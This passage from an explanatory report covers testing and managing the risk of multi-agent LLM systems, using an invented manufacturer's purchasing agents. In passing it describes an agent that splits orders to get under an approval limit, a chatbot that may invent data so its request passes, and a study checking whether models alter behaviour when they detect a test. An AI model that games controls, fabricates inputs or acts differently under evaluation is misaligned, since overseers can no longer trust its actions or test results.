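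Deciding what "best" means is harder. Quarterly profit leaves out the later sales lost when customers find an empty shelf and never come back, and the finance team may value spare cash more than the inventory team does. The same purchases could fall 5% short of the best result under one team's weights and 30% short under the other's, so the firm has to agree on the weights before it runs the test.

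## When test results can be trusted

The manufacturer's simulation estimated 1.8 events a year, where an event is a misread forecast that all three downstream agents act on. Whether the firm can rely on that estimate depends on its *validity*, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapted five kinds of validity from psychological testing to AI, and Reid and colleagues applied them to multi-agent systems.

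### Five kinds of validity

Validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a test, not of the test itself. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The manufacturer's 2,000 charts are good evidence that the forecasting agent misreads about 0.2% of similar charts, but very weak evidence that it understands sales reports.

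Suppose the engineers count the messages in which one agent agrees with another and conclude from a high count that the agents coordinate well. Reid and colleagues use this measure to illustrate one kind of validity, but it has problems with all five kinds.

| Kind | Question | Problem with counting agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | If every plan in the test is sound, the test can't show whether the agents would object to a bad one |
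| Criterion | Does the result match or predict something people already trust? | The count may not predict whether orders match what the factory needs |
| Construct | Does the test measure the abstract quality it claims to measure? | Agents also agree when they conform or misunderstand one another |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Agents that work well together over 4 messages may not do so over 400 |
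| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Engineers who want a higher count may reword the prompts so that agents stop objecting |

The misread forecast would score highly because the procurement, production and logistics agents all accept it. The engineers could find this problem by checking whether runs with more agreement also have better outcomes. They could also check whether the agreement count rises with the share of correct answers that agents drop under peer pressure. If it does, they are probably measuring conformity.

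The kind of validity that needs the most scrutiny depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether the claim is about a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, or a *construct*, an abstract quality such as coordination. Content and external validity always need checking. Criterion validity matters most when someone measures one thing to predict another, and construct validity matters most when the claim is about a construct.

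The number of bad orders in a year is a criterion, so the manufacturer doesn't have to settle what "reliability" means before using its estimate. It does have to ask whether the 2,000 charts include the layouts its sales offices use, and whether the simulated factory behaves like the real one. If the simulated factory behaves differently, the manufacturer can still make the narrower claim about charts.

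### Why simulations mislead

A simulation leaves things out to make testing practical, and Reid and colleagues warn that these omissions can compound. The length of the test is usually cut first. Agents adapt to each other, so a short run may measure behaviour that won't last. In the dispute over $9,999 orders, the inventory agent began splitting its purchases only after the cash agent had introduced an approval limit. A test that ended before the splitting began would have found no problem with either agent.

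Engineers tend to give simulated agents fewer tools and tidier inputs. A simulated procurement agent might have a single function for placing orders. Once deployed, it might also have email, and could ask a supplier to set aside steel without any order appearing in the log. Testing with fewer tools also doesn't show whether the agent can pick the right one from a long list.

A simulation also fixes who belongs to the system, but real membership can change. The manufacturer may have tested its agents with simulated suppliers that follow simple rules. If a supplier later connects its own agent, the procurement agent will face a counterparty that can bargain, misunderstand and adapt, and the old results will no longer describe the system in use.

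Each detail that engineers add to a simulation makes it look more like a factory, but also gives them another value to match to the specific factory they are modelling, so added realism helps less than one might expect. If simulated suppliers query a third of all strange orders and the real ones query hardly any, the simulation will look convincing but understate the losses.

The same problem arises when a language model stands in for a person, such as the buyer who approves large orders. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open-weight models in repeated games on networks and found that a group of agents could show a level of cooperation similar to that of people even though the individual agents did not behave like people. A simulated buyer could reject a realistic number of orders but reject different ones than a real buyer would.

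### What behaviour in games predicts

The external validity of resource-sharing games is hard to judge because they involve real conflicts between individual and shared interests but are much simpler than any company. In GovSim, the best-known example, five agents share a resource in a scenario about fishing, grazing or pollution. Each month they discuss the resource and decide how much to take, and it collapses if they take too much for too long. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced the game, reported that even the best model of the time kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs.

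Overfishing in GovSim might be a warning to a firm whose agents share a budget, but the result may not apply to that firm. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes that all five agents in a GovSim run use the same model, and a firm's agents may use different ones. The firm also needs to know whether an agent that overfishes in a game would overspend a real budget.

One way to find out is to change a game's presentation while keeping its incentives the same. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) does this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It presents 490 of these dilemmas as realistic stories, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Two copies of the same model both cooperated in 47% of cases, averaged over 15 models.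 With only the payoffs and no story, the average rate of mutual defection was 91%.

Adding numerical payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect. The share of best joint outcomes fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game. It fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, barely changed for others, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. A firm therefore can't correct a game result by subtracting the same amount for every model.

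*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) also estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when a game is described as sharing with friends than when it is described as business, although the payoffs are identical. This evidence is weaker because it relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications about GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) adds that a cooperation rate measured with a single set of payoffs may be an artefact of the size of those payoffs.

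There is also evidence that models behave consistently. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models on two versions of the Centipede Game, in which players repeatedly choose whether to end the game or pass. The choice of model affected play more than the version of the game or the type of prompt did. But the two versions are far more alike than a game and a purchasing department, so a model's behaviour in a game may not predict its behaviour in purchasing.

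The most direct test compares how models play games with how well they do other tasks. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open-weight models play six games, then had teams of agents built on each model analyse data and write scientific reports using a shared budget. The models' play predicted the quality of the teams' work, even after controlling for model size and benchmark scores. In one game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own contribution, and one poor contribution can ruin the group's output. Teams built on models that drew more from this pool wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports.

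The results for the game most like GovSim are harder to use. Models that took more from the shared resource wrote less accurate reports but scored higher on quality. In a version where players could punish each other, models that took more scored lower on quality. Each standard deviation of taking was associated with a change in quality of +0.65 in the first version and −0.52 in the second, which are large changes on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that takes a lot in one version presumably takes a lot in the other, so the analysis may have had trouble separating the two effects. The teams completed 17,388 runs, but each model has only one average score per game, so the comparison depends on 41 models.

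Kumar and colleagues also found that prompting agents to consider what other agents know and intend moved their play in games closer to the best joint outcome. On the science tasks, the same kind of prompt made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. A firm that used games to choose its controls could therefore adopt one that does little for its real work.

The games are faster to run, though. One round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 10.4 minutes for a single science run. The manufacturer could reasonably use them to decide which models to test first, but it should not put a rate of overfishing into its calculation of bad orders, because nobody has shown how to convert one into the other. The science tasks have limits too, since they used synthetic data and an LLM to score the reports.

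### Calibrating an LLM judge

Large tests produce more text than people can read, so engineers often use a language model as a judge to look for failures in it. Reid and colleagues recommend calibrating the judge by having people label a sample of logs without seeing the judge's labels, then comparing the two sets of labels.

Cobben and colleagues, for example, used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to classify the reasoning that models wrote during the games, and checked its classifications against those of two experts on 60 samples. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 and 0.72 between Claude and each expert, and 0.79 between the two experts. Claude therefore agreed with each expert almost as much as they agreed with each other, which is about as much as can be expected when the experts themselves disagree.

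Kappa alone doesn't tell the manufacturer how to correct a failure rate. For that, it needs the judge's detection rate (the share of real failures that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound runs that it flags):

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In an invented example, a judge flags 5% of conversations as misunderstandings. It detects 80% of real misunderstandings and wrongly flags 2% of sound conversations. The true rate of misunderstandings is then (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%.

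The same judge would be nearly useless for counting misread charts. If 2 forecasts in 1,000 are wrong, it would raise about 20 false alarms and find fewer than two real errors. It would also be hard to calibrate, since a random sample of 60 forecasts would most likely contain no errors. The engineers would have to measure the detection rate by adding known failures, and the false-alarm rate by using a large random sample.

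Reid and colleagues advise recalibrating the judge whenever the task, the links between agents, the agents' models or the judge itself changes. A judge that detects misunderstandings about steel may miss those about freight. A new model may also make mistakes the judge has never had to detect.

A judge can also share the errors of the system it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. If the manufacturer's judge also reads "10.5K" as 105,000, it will approve the forecast that caused the trouble. The engineers avoided this in their test by using sales reports with figures that a person had checked.

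Judges may also prefer the style of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score other models in their own family higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A high score may be deserved, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with trusted judgements of the same answers before calling any difference a bias. Collecting trusted judgements for a large test is expensive, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) offers a correction for panels of judges that doesn't need a trusted score for every answer.

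### Agents' explanations of their actions

Many LLM agents write out their reasoning before they act, and engineers can ask them to explain an action afterwards. Both kinds of text help engineers find possible causes, but Reid and colleagues warn that the text may not reflect the computation that produced the action. The clearest sign of this is when an agent reasons that it should do one thing and then does another. This is a problem of construct validity, because a test meant to reveal an agent's reasoning may only measure how well it writes plausible explanations.

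Written reasoning can still help predict what an agent will do. In the 12,255 samples that Cobben and colleagues examined, agents more often reasoned about maximising their own payoff before bad joint outcomes and about everyone's welfare before good ones. This doesn't show that the reasoning caused their choices.

Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so Cobben and colleagues had a judge search the reasoning of 10 models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. The average rate was 0.34%, and no model exceeded 2%. These low rates are reassuring about what the models wrote, but a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

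A better check is to change whatever the agent says it relied on. Suppose the production agent says it rearranged the factory because the supplier had confirmed the order. Engineers can rerun the same situation several times without the confirmation. If the agent rearranges the factory just as often, its explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

### When several methods agree

Because each method has weaknesses, Reid and colleagues recommend collecting evidence from several and investigating any disagreement. Agreement adds little if the methods miss the same failures. Three checks that each miss a certain failure 20% of the time will all miss it in 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if they always miss the same cases.

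*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's own description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Without the human ratings, the judges and the self-descriptions would have appeared to confirm each other. Adding more judges reduces the random differences between them but does not remove any bias they share.

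Errors can also build up when testing methods are used in sequence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how problems compound through the layers of an automated testing pipeline. For example, if a simulation reproduces 80% of the kinds of failure that occur in use, and a judge recognises 80% of those, the final report covers only 64% of the kinds that occur.

The manufacturer should write down what each method depends on. A simulation, a judge and an agent's explanation may all depend on one language model, and the simulation and the judge may also use the same past sales reports. A monthly count of unused steel in the warehouse depends on neither the model nor the reports. The count would arrive too late to prevent an order and could not show which agent was at fault, but if it matched the other results, that would be much stronger evidence than agreement among the other three methods.

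### The safety factor

Even good evidence from a simulation leaves some gap between the simulation and the factory. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for it with a *safety factor*. If a failure occurs at rate *p* in simulation, the estimated rate in deployment is

deployment rate = *p* × *n*

where *n* is the safety factor. They advise a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex environment. If the manufacturer chooses a factor of 3, which is another invented number, its 1.8 events a year become 5.4.

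The safety factor makes the engineers' doubts explicit, so a director can ask why they chose 3 rather than 2 or 10. At present the engineers would have no good answer, because Reid and colleagues give no values and nobody seems to have calibrated such a factor for groups of LLM agents by comparing failure rates in simulation with those in use. Structural engineers also use safety factors, but they can check theirs against long experience of real buildings.

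The firm can at least work out what its factor implies. Downstream agents already let through 90% of misread forecasts, so that part of the estimate can hardly get worse. For the total to reach 5.4 events, the forecasting agent would have to misread about 0.6% of charts in use instead of 0.2%. That might be plausible if current sales reports are messier than the old ones in the test, which someone can check by looking at them.

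If the firm saw no events in the first three months, that would not show whether the yearly rate was 1.8 or 5.4. With 250 forecasts in that period, the chance of seeing no events would be 64% at the lower rate and 26% at the higher one. A full year without an event would be much stronger evidence against 5.4, since the chance of that at this rate is about 0.5%.

The uncertainty from limited testing also remains after multiplying by 3. The earlier range of 0.5 to 4.6 events becomes roughly 1.5 to 14, and directors who see only the estimate of 5.4 might think it is much more precise than it is.

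If the simulation never produces a failure, multiplying the failure rate by three has no effect, because the result is still zero. Suppose the logistics agent never sends trucks to the wrong state in 300 full runs. Reid and colleagues warn against treating such a result as proof of safety, but they don't say what number to use instead of zero. The firm can use the 95% upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, and multiply it by three to get 3%, or 30 misdirected shipments per 1,000 forecasts. This indicates that 300 runs are too few to rule out a serious problem, but it doesn't predict that 30 shipments will be misdirected.

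Even the upper limit covers only failures that the simulation could have produced. If the engineers left out a shared calendar, the simulation, like a hazard analysis, will miss any failure that depends on it, whether they do 300 runs or 300,000.

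## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The manufacturer's engineers expect 5.4 events a year, including the safety factor. The directors can't judge whether that is too many until they know what an event does and whom it affects. They also need a limit to compare the estimate with, ideally one they wrote down before seeing it.

### From failure to consequence

Reid and colleagues group consequences by who suffers them: the organisation, individuals or society. If agents that screen job applicants adopt one another's mistakes, the people they wrongly reject suffer most. If an investment firm's agents share a model and all misjudge the market, the firm loses money, and their many similar trades could also destabilise part of the market.

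The seriousness of the harm also depends on its reach, speed, reversibility and knock-on effects. In the supply chain, a surplus order mainly costs the firm money, but workers also do needless overtime, and a small supplier may hire staff for an order that the firm then cancels. Agents can place orders and book trucks within minutes, so a manager who reviews purchases once a week will usually find out too late to stop them.

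Slow harm can be just as costly. When the inventory agent splits its purchases into lots of $9,999, the firm loses only a small discount on each one, but the losses continue until somebody adds them up. Reid and colleagues suggest that the firm could rate this disruption as likely, persistent and cascading, since it also leaves shelves empty and damages the firm's reputation with customers.

Some harm is permanent. The manufacturer can resell surplus steel at a loss, but nobody can recall a personnel record once an agent has passed it to the wrong department. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can leak such records even when each is doing its job correctly. They also warn of skill atrophy, in which people who only supervise a task forget how to do it. A firm whose planners haven't made a forecast for three years may be unable to switch off the agents and return to its old methods.

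The manufacturer estimates that an event costs $400,000 on average, which is another invented number. This is less than the millions committed in the original story because the firm can resell or use some of the materials, and because some misreadings are smaller than tenfold.

### The same failure in two deployments

A failure rate alone doesn't determine whether a system is safe enough to use, because the harm from each failure also matters. The manufacturer's error, a misread number that several agents accept, has a simulated rate of 1.8 per 1,000 tasks. If agents drafting another organisation's staff newsletter made this error at the same rate, an editor would correct about two wrong figures in every thousand items. If agents preparing doses of medicine in a hospital did so, about two patients in every thousand would receive the wrong dose.

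A vendor could truthfully describe both systems as 99.8% reliable. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation might accept a higher failure rate, with fewer controls, where the potential harm is minor. The newsletter system could probably run as it is. The hospital would need far stronger evidence and controls, or it should keep the agents away from doses.

### Four ways to set a limit

Risk criteria turn a general willingness to take risks into limits that people can apply. ISO expects top management to guide the development of these criteria and communicate them, so an engineer who chooses an alarm threshold shouldn't have to guess the limit.

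The directors should also say whether gains can offset losses. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) warns that some standards, unlike ISO 31000, count only harm as risk. The manufacturer might reasonably let savings from automated purchasing offset the cost of surplus steel, but it shouldn't let them offset an injury to a worker.

**Expected loss** is the number of events a year multiplied by the average cost of each:

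expected loss = events per year × average cost per event

Expected loss makes it easy to compare a risk with the price of a control, or to add up several risks. But it is an average, and very different patterns of loss can have the same average. If nine events in ten cost $100,000 and the tenth costs $3.1 million, the average is $400,000, the same as if every event cost $400,000. A large company might treat the two cases alike, but a small one might not survive the $3.1 million loss. Calculating expected loss also requires putting a price on every harm, and the total doesn't show who bears the losses.

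**A ceiling on frequency** limits how often an event may happen, whatever it costs. It is useful when the cost is hard to estimate, such as when repeated cancellations make suppliers reluctant to deal with the firm. The ceiling must apply to a long-run average, because events cluster by chance. If events occur independently at an average of one every two years, about 26% of two-year periods will contain at least two. People must also be able to count the events, which is difficult when agents have open-ended tasks.

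**A separate limit for catastrophes** covers losses that an organisation couldn't recover from. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $50 million adds only $50,000 to the expected yearly loss, so it could easily pass a limit on expected loss. The directors might therefore also require the chance of any loss above $20 million to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

This limit matters especially for groups of agents that share a model. Reid and colleagues warn that using one model throughout a government or multinational company exposes the whole organisation to any flaw in it, even though it may seem cautious. Suppose each of 100 offices has a 1% chance of failing in a year. On average, one office fails each year, whether the offices use separate models or share one. All 100 will almost never fail together if their failures are independent, but there is a 1% chance each year that they will if they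 all depend on the same flaw.

Testing can't show that a firm meets such a strict limit. At 1,000 forecasts a year, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year works out to roughly 1 in 10 million per forecast, and the firm would need about 30 million runs without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. The firm needs another argument, such as showing that the agents have no authority to commit $20 million.

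Under the **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) rule, an organisation must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost far more than the reduction is worth. For example, it would have to add a $5,000 check that prevents $30,000 of expected losses, even if the risk were already within its other limits. ALARP sets no fixed threshold, so a risk that is acceptable now may become unacceptable when a cheaper measure appears. On its own, ALARP could also permit a very dangerous system if every improvement were expensive, so it works best for risks already below a fixed upper limit.

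### The dispute over risk matrices

Many organisations judge risks with a matrix, a grid of frequency against severity. The colour of each cell, often green, yellow or red, gives the risk's priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt matrices, although little research had rigorously shown that they improve decisions.

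Cox also found mathematical problems with risk matrices. One is that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, as the risk consultant Talbot (2018) summarises. A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) shows by retelling Cox's example of two fuel leaks.

The manufacturer could run into both problems with an ordinary-looking grid:

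| | Under $100,000 an event | $100,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 events a year | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 1 to 10 events a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Under 1 event a year | Green | Green | Yellow |

The misread forecast, with 5.4 events a year at $400,000 each, is yellow and has an expected annual loss of $2.16 million. A failure that happens 1.1 times a year and costs $110,000 is also yellow, although its expected loss is only about one-eighteenth as large. A failure that happens 1.1 times a year and costs $1.1 million is red, but its expected loss is $1.21 million, so managers who treated it before the misread forecast would be treating the smaller expected loss first.

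Better colouring can prevent some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's conditions for a matrix to agree with a numerical ranking. A basic one is that every red risk should be larger than every green one. The manufacturer's grid meets it, because green risks cost at most $1 million a year and red ones at least that much. But yellow risks have no upper limit in the bottom right corner, so a failure with a 1-in-10 yearly chance of costing $100 million would also be yellow. This makes the grid least reliable for the rare disasters that matter most.

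Talbot defends matrices, saying that they prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and help keep a workshop on track. They also give decision makers a concise picture of complicated data. In another article, Talbot largely accepts the critics' findings but argues that considering a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs doesn't reflect how people use matrices in practice.

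This defence works if people discuss the underlying figures and use the grid only to display them. It doesn't answer Cox's objection to ranking risks by colour, because a workshop can still end with the wrong risk at the top. The benefits Talbot lists are plausible, but they also need testing. The manufacturer already has a rate and a cost for the misread forecast, so converting them into a colour would only lose information. A matrix could still help it decide which of its unmeasured failures to measure first.

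### What EU law requires

Companies can choose most of their own risk criteria, but the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, restricts that choice for high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of such a system has to manage its risks throughout its life, in four steps:

1. Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
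2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that come to light in data collected once the system is on the market.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks identified in step 1.

The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for risks it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It has to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined in advance.

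After these measures, the provider has to judge whether the relevant residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are both acceptable. The provider may have to reject the overall risk even if it accepts the risk from each hazard separately. For example, if a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% yearly chance of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury is about 18% a year.

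Article 9 gives no number for an acceptable risk, and researchers disagree about how to decide what is acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable and recommended adding reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations. The final article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, but doesn't mention weighing costs against benefits. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the article using ALARP and related principles. That would give providers a familiar method, but ALARP lets them stop when a measure costs far too much, which the article's phrase "technically feasible", read literally, does not allow.

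Article 9's limit on which risks count may matter a great deal for multi-agent systems, because some failures depend on another company's agent, which the provider can't redesign. The provider could argue that Article 9 doesn't cover such a failure, although a regulator might reply that the provider could have restricted which agents its system connects to. ISO's approach of recording even the risks an organisation can't treat itself is safer, because somebody else may be able to treat them.

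The duty falls on providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, these can include those who develop an AI system, even a firm that builds one for its own use. A system can be high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products or because of its purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system in one of these areas may be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm.

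Forecasting demand and buying steel are not on the list, and Article 9 doesn't cover purely financial losses anyway. The production agent needs a closer look because it moves workers between product lines, and the employment category includes systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that only requests 20 workers is probably outside that category, but one that picks the 20 fastest may fall within it.

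Providers don't have to comply with Article 9 yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this six days beforehand. The article will apply to the eight areas of use from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. It will generally cover systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. A company that adds an agent or replaces a model after the relevant date will have to decide whether that change is significant.

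### The manufacturer's verdict

Since the law leaves the manufacturer free to decide how many surplus orders it can tolerate, the directors set two limits for this failure. They will accept an average of at most one event every two years, and an expected loss of at most $250,000 a year. The risk has to meet both. (These limits are invented too.) The current estimate is

5.4 events a year × $400,000 an event = $2.16 million a year

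This is nearly 11 times the ceiling on frequency and nearly 9 times the limit on expected loss, so the risk needs treatment. Any risk that remains after treatment must meet both limits. At $400,000 an event, the frequency ceiling is stricter, because half an event a year would cost $200,000, which is below the loss limit.

The estimates could be wrong in several ways, but most of the errors wouldn't change the verdict:

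| If... | Events a year | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right | 5.4 | $2.16 million | Treat |
| The firm needs no safety factor | 1.8 | $720,000 | Treat |
| The misreading rate is at the bottom of its range | 1.5 | $590,000 | Treat |
| Other agents let through 78% of errors instead of 90% | 4.7 | $1.87 million | Treat |
| An event costs only $40,000 | 5.4 | $216,000 | Treat |
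| The misreading rate is at the bottom of its range *and* the firm needs no safety factor | 0.49 | $196,000 | Accept |

The risk would exceed the ceiling on frequency even if events cost nothing, so refining the $400,000 estimate of the cost per event would not by itself change the decision to treat the risk.

The only case in the table that passes requires two errors in the firm's favour. To keep the firm within the ceiling, the forecasting agent would have to misread fewer than about 0.056% of charts in use. If that had also been its true rate in the test, the chance of seeing four or more misreadings in 2,000 charts would have been less than 3%. Current sales reports would also have to be no harder to read than the old ones. The directors can therefore be fairly confident in their verdict, even though they have little idea whether the true number of events is closer to 2 or 10.

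An error in the other direction would affect the treatment. With a safety factor of 10, the estimate would be 18 events a year. The verdict would be the same, but the firm would have to cut the rate by a factor of 36 instead of about 11. A control that seemed sufficient for 5.4 events a year could leave far too many events.

### When more testing is worth its cost

More evidence is worth gathering only if it could change what the firm does. Suppose the engineers propose testing another 6,000 charts before the directors decide whether to treat the risk. The best possible result would be no further errors, making 4 misreadings in 8,000 charts. That would lower the simulated estimate to 0.45 events a year, or 1.35 with the safety factor of 3, which is still above the ceiling. If the directors intend to keep that factor, the test can't change their decision. Checking whether current reports are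 messier than the old ones would be more useful, because the result could justify a different factor.

The case is different when a risk is close to the limit or nobody has measured it. For example, the procurement and logistics agents may disagree about what a delivery date means. Suppose each misunderstanding costs $10,000, and the engineers think there is a 70% chance that it happens twice a year and a 30% chance that it happens 30 times. A control that prevents all of them costs $80,000 a year. If the firm judges this risk by cost alone, its choices look like this:

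- Without the control, the expected loss is 0.7 × $20,000 + 0.3 × $300,000 = $104,000. The firm would therefore buy the control for $80,000.
- If a perfect test first revealed the true rate, the firm would buy the control only when the rate was high. Its expected cost would be 0.7 × $20,000 + 0.3 × $80,000 = $38,000.

The difference, $42,000, is the most the firm should pay for a test if it plans to run the system for one year. A real test would leave some doubt, so it would be worth less. If the system will run for several years, the test could be worth more, because the firm would save money every year it avoided an unnecessary control.

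The value of testing falls as the firm becomes more certain. If the engineers were already 95% sure that the misunderstanding happened only twice a year, the firm would go without the control, and even a perfect test would be worth only $11,000. This calculation depends on the engineers' probabilities, which may be little more than guesses, but they can redo it with other guesses in a few minutes. That is much cheaper than running a test that could not have affected the decision.

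The firm clearly needs to treat the risk of a misread forecast, so it should spend its testing budget on comparing controls. Testing another thousand charts would be more useful if the engineers ran them with and without a proposed check, since the firm could use the results to choose which check to buy.

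## Controls that reduce the risk

The directors have decided to treat the risk of a misread forecast, but checking the forecast is only one way to do so. ISO 31000 gives several general options, and a firm that starts by comparing checks may overlook a simpler treatment.

### Options for treatment

| Option | In a multi-agent system |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | The manufacturer takes purchasing away from its agents and gives it back to human buyers |
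| Remove the source | Sales offices send their figures in a data file, so the forecasting agent has no chart to misread |
| Change the likelihood | Software holds back any forecast far above last year's sales |
| Change the consequences | Suppliers agree to let the firm cancel an order within two days |
| Share the risk | The vendor that supplied the agents agrees to pay part of any loss |
| Retain the risk | The directors accept the surplus orders that other measures don't stop |

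Removing the source is attractive because nobody then has to detect the error. But if the manufacturer's sales offices needed a year to change their reports, the firm would need another treatment in the meantime.

A firm can also remove sources of risk by using fewer agents. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider whether an LLM workflow, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, could do the job. If the logistics agent only has to work out how many trucks an order fills, an ordinary program could replace it. The program can't misinterpret another agent's message, but it would still book trucks for 105,000 units, so this change wouldn't treat the misread forecast.

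Sharing a risk shifts some of the loss to another party without reducing the total. If the vendor pays for half the surplus steel, the manufacturer loses less money, but workers still do the same needless overtime.

### Where controls act

In their second report, Reid and colleagues trace each failure along a causal path:

risk factor → failure mode → consequence

*Prevention* controls act between the risk factor and the failure. They can change the risk factor, for example by giving one of the manufacturer's agents the missing job of checking the whole plan. They can also interrupt the mechanism that leads from the risk factor to the failure, for example by making the procurement agent query unusual quantities. *Recovery* controls act once the failure has begun. They detect it and limit the damage, for example by cancelling the steel order.

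*Foundational* controls provide what the other controls depend on, such as identities, logs and shared records. A log doesn't stop a wrong order, but the engineers may need it to find the last correct forecast. *Assurance* activities test the other controls. Both types are easy to cut from a budget because neither prevents a loss directly.

Only some of ISO's risk treatment options appear on this path. Removing a risk's source and changing its likelihood are prevention, and changing its consequences is recovery. Avoiding, sharing and retaining a risk are decisions about whether to run the system and who bears the loss when it fails. A firm that works only from a list of controls could overlook these three options.

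Whether a control is prevention or recovery depends on which event counts as the failure. Reid and colleagues list range checks on handoffs as recovery because the checks run after an agent has made an error. For the manufacturer, the same check is prevention because it counts an event only when all three downstream agents act on a misread forecast. This classification affects the risk calculation, since prevention reduces the number of events and recovery reduces the cost of each one.

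One control can also help prevent several kinds of failure. Free-form messages between agents contribute to misunderstandings, cascades and leaks of private data, and structured handoffs make all three less likely. If the manufacturer judges structured handoffs only by the surplus orders they prevent, it will undervalue them.

### Checking messages and plans

Structured handoffs mainly address communication failures. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain English, without including the contractor's location or the class to book. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, but in this case it mistakes the contractor for an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

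In a structured handoff, the request has separate fields for the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent finds both empty and asks the chatbot to get the missing details. This works only if the chatbot can leave a field empty. If the software rejects incomplete requests, an LLM chatbot may invent an airport to get the request accepted.

The manufacturer's forecasts could have fields for the product, quantity, unit, period and source page. Since 105,000 would still be a valid entry, the firm also needs a rule about which quantities are plausible. The structured handoff makes this rule easy to apply because the software doesn't have to extract the quantity from a sentence. It also gives engineers a fixed place to attach a log.

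**Checking the final output against the original task** addresses cascades. A separate verifier receives the original task and the finished plan, and checks whether the plan achieves the task.

The verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from the forecast, such as past sales. If it has only the forecast and the plan, it will find that they match. The check also has to happen before the agents commit the firm to anything. The procurement agent now places rush orders before the production agent has done any planning. The agents would have to draft the whole plan first and place orders only after the verifier had passed it.

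Shared files also need checking. One control is to label every file with its creator and the evidence behind it. In the search for the 93 contacts, such labels would have distinguished the empty file from a real list.

### Making agreement more informative

Using different models can reduce false consensus caused by shared blind spots. The firm first lists which agents share a base model, training data or prompts. It then changes those whose agreement it relies on, starting with any that check another agent's work.

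Even different models share many errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

Blind voting addresses the other cause of false consensus, which is agents persuading one another. Each agent submits an answer before it can see the others'. Software outside the group should collect the answers, because agents that store their votes in a shared file can read one another's. In the product-launch panel, a blind first vote would at least have recorded any support for trade shows before the argument for social media began.

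If the agents then discuss their answers, the firm can vary who contributes first, so the same agent doesn't always set the direction. It can also prompt one agent to argue against the majority. False consensus tends to build up over many rounds, so Reid and colleagues suggest shortening or summarising the history each agent sees.

### Limiting authority

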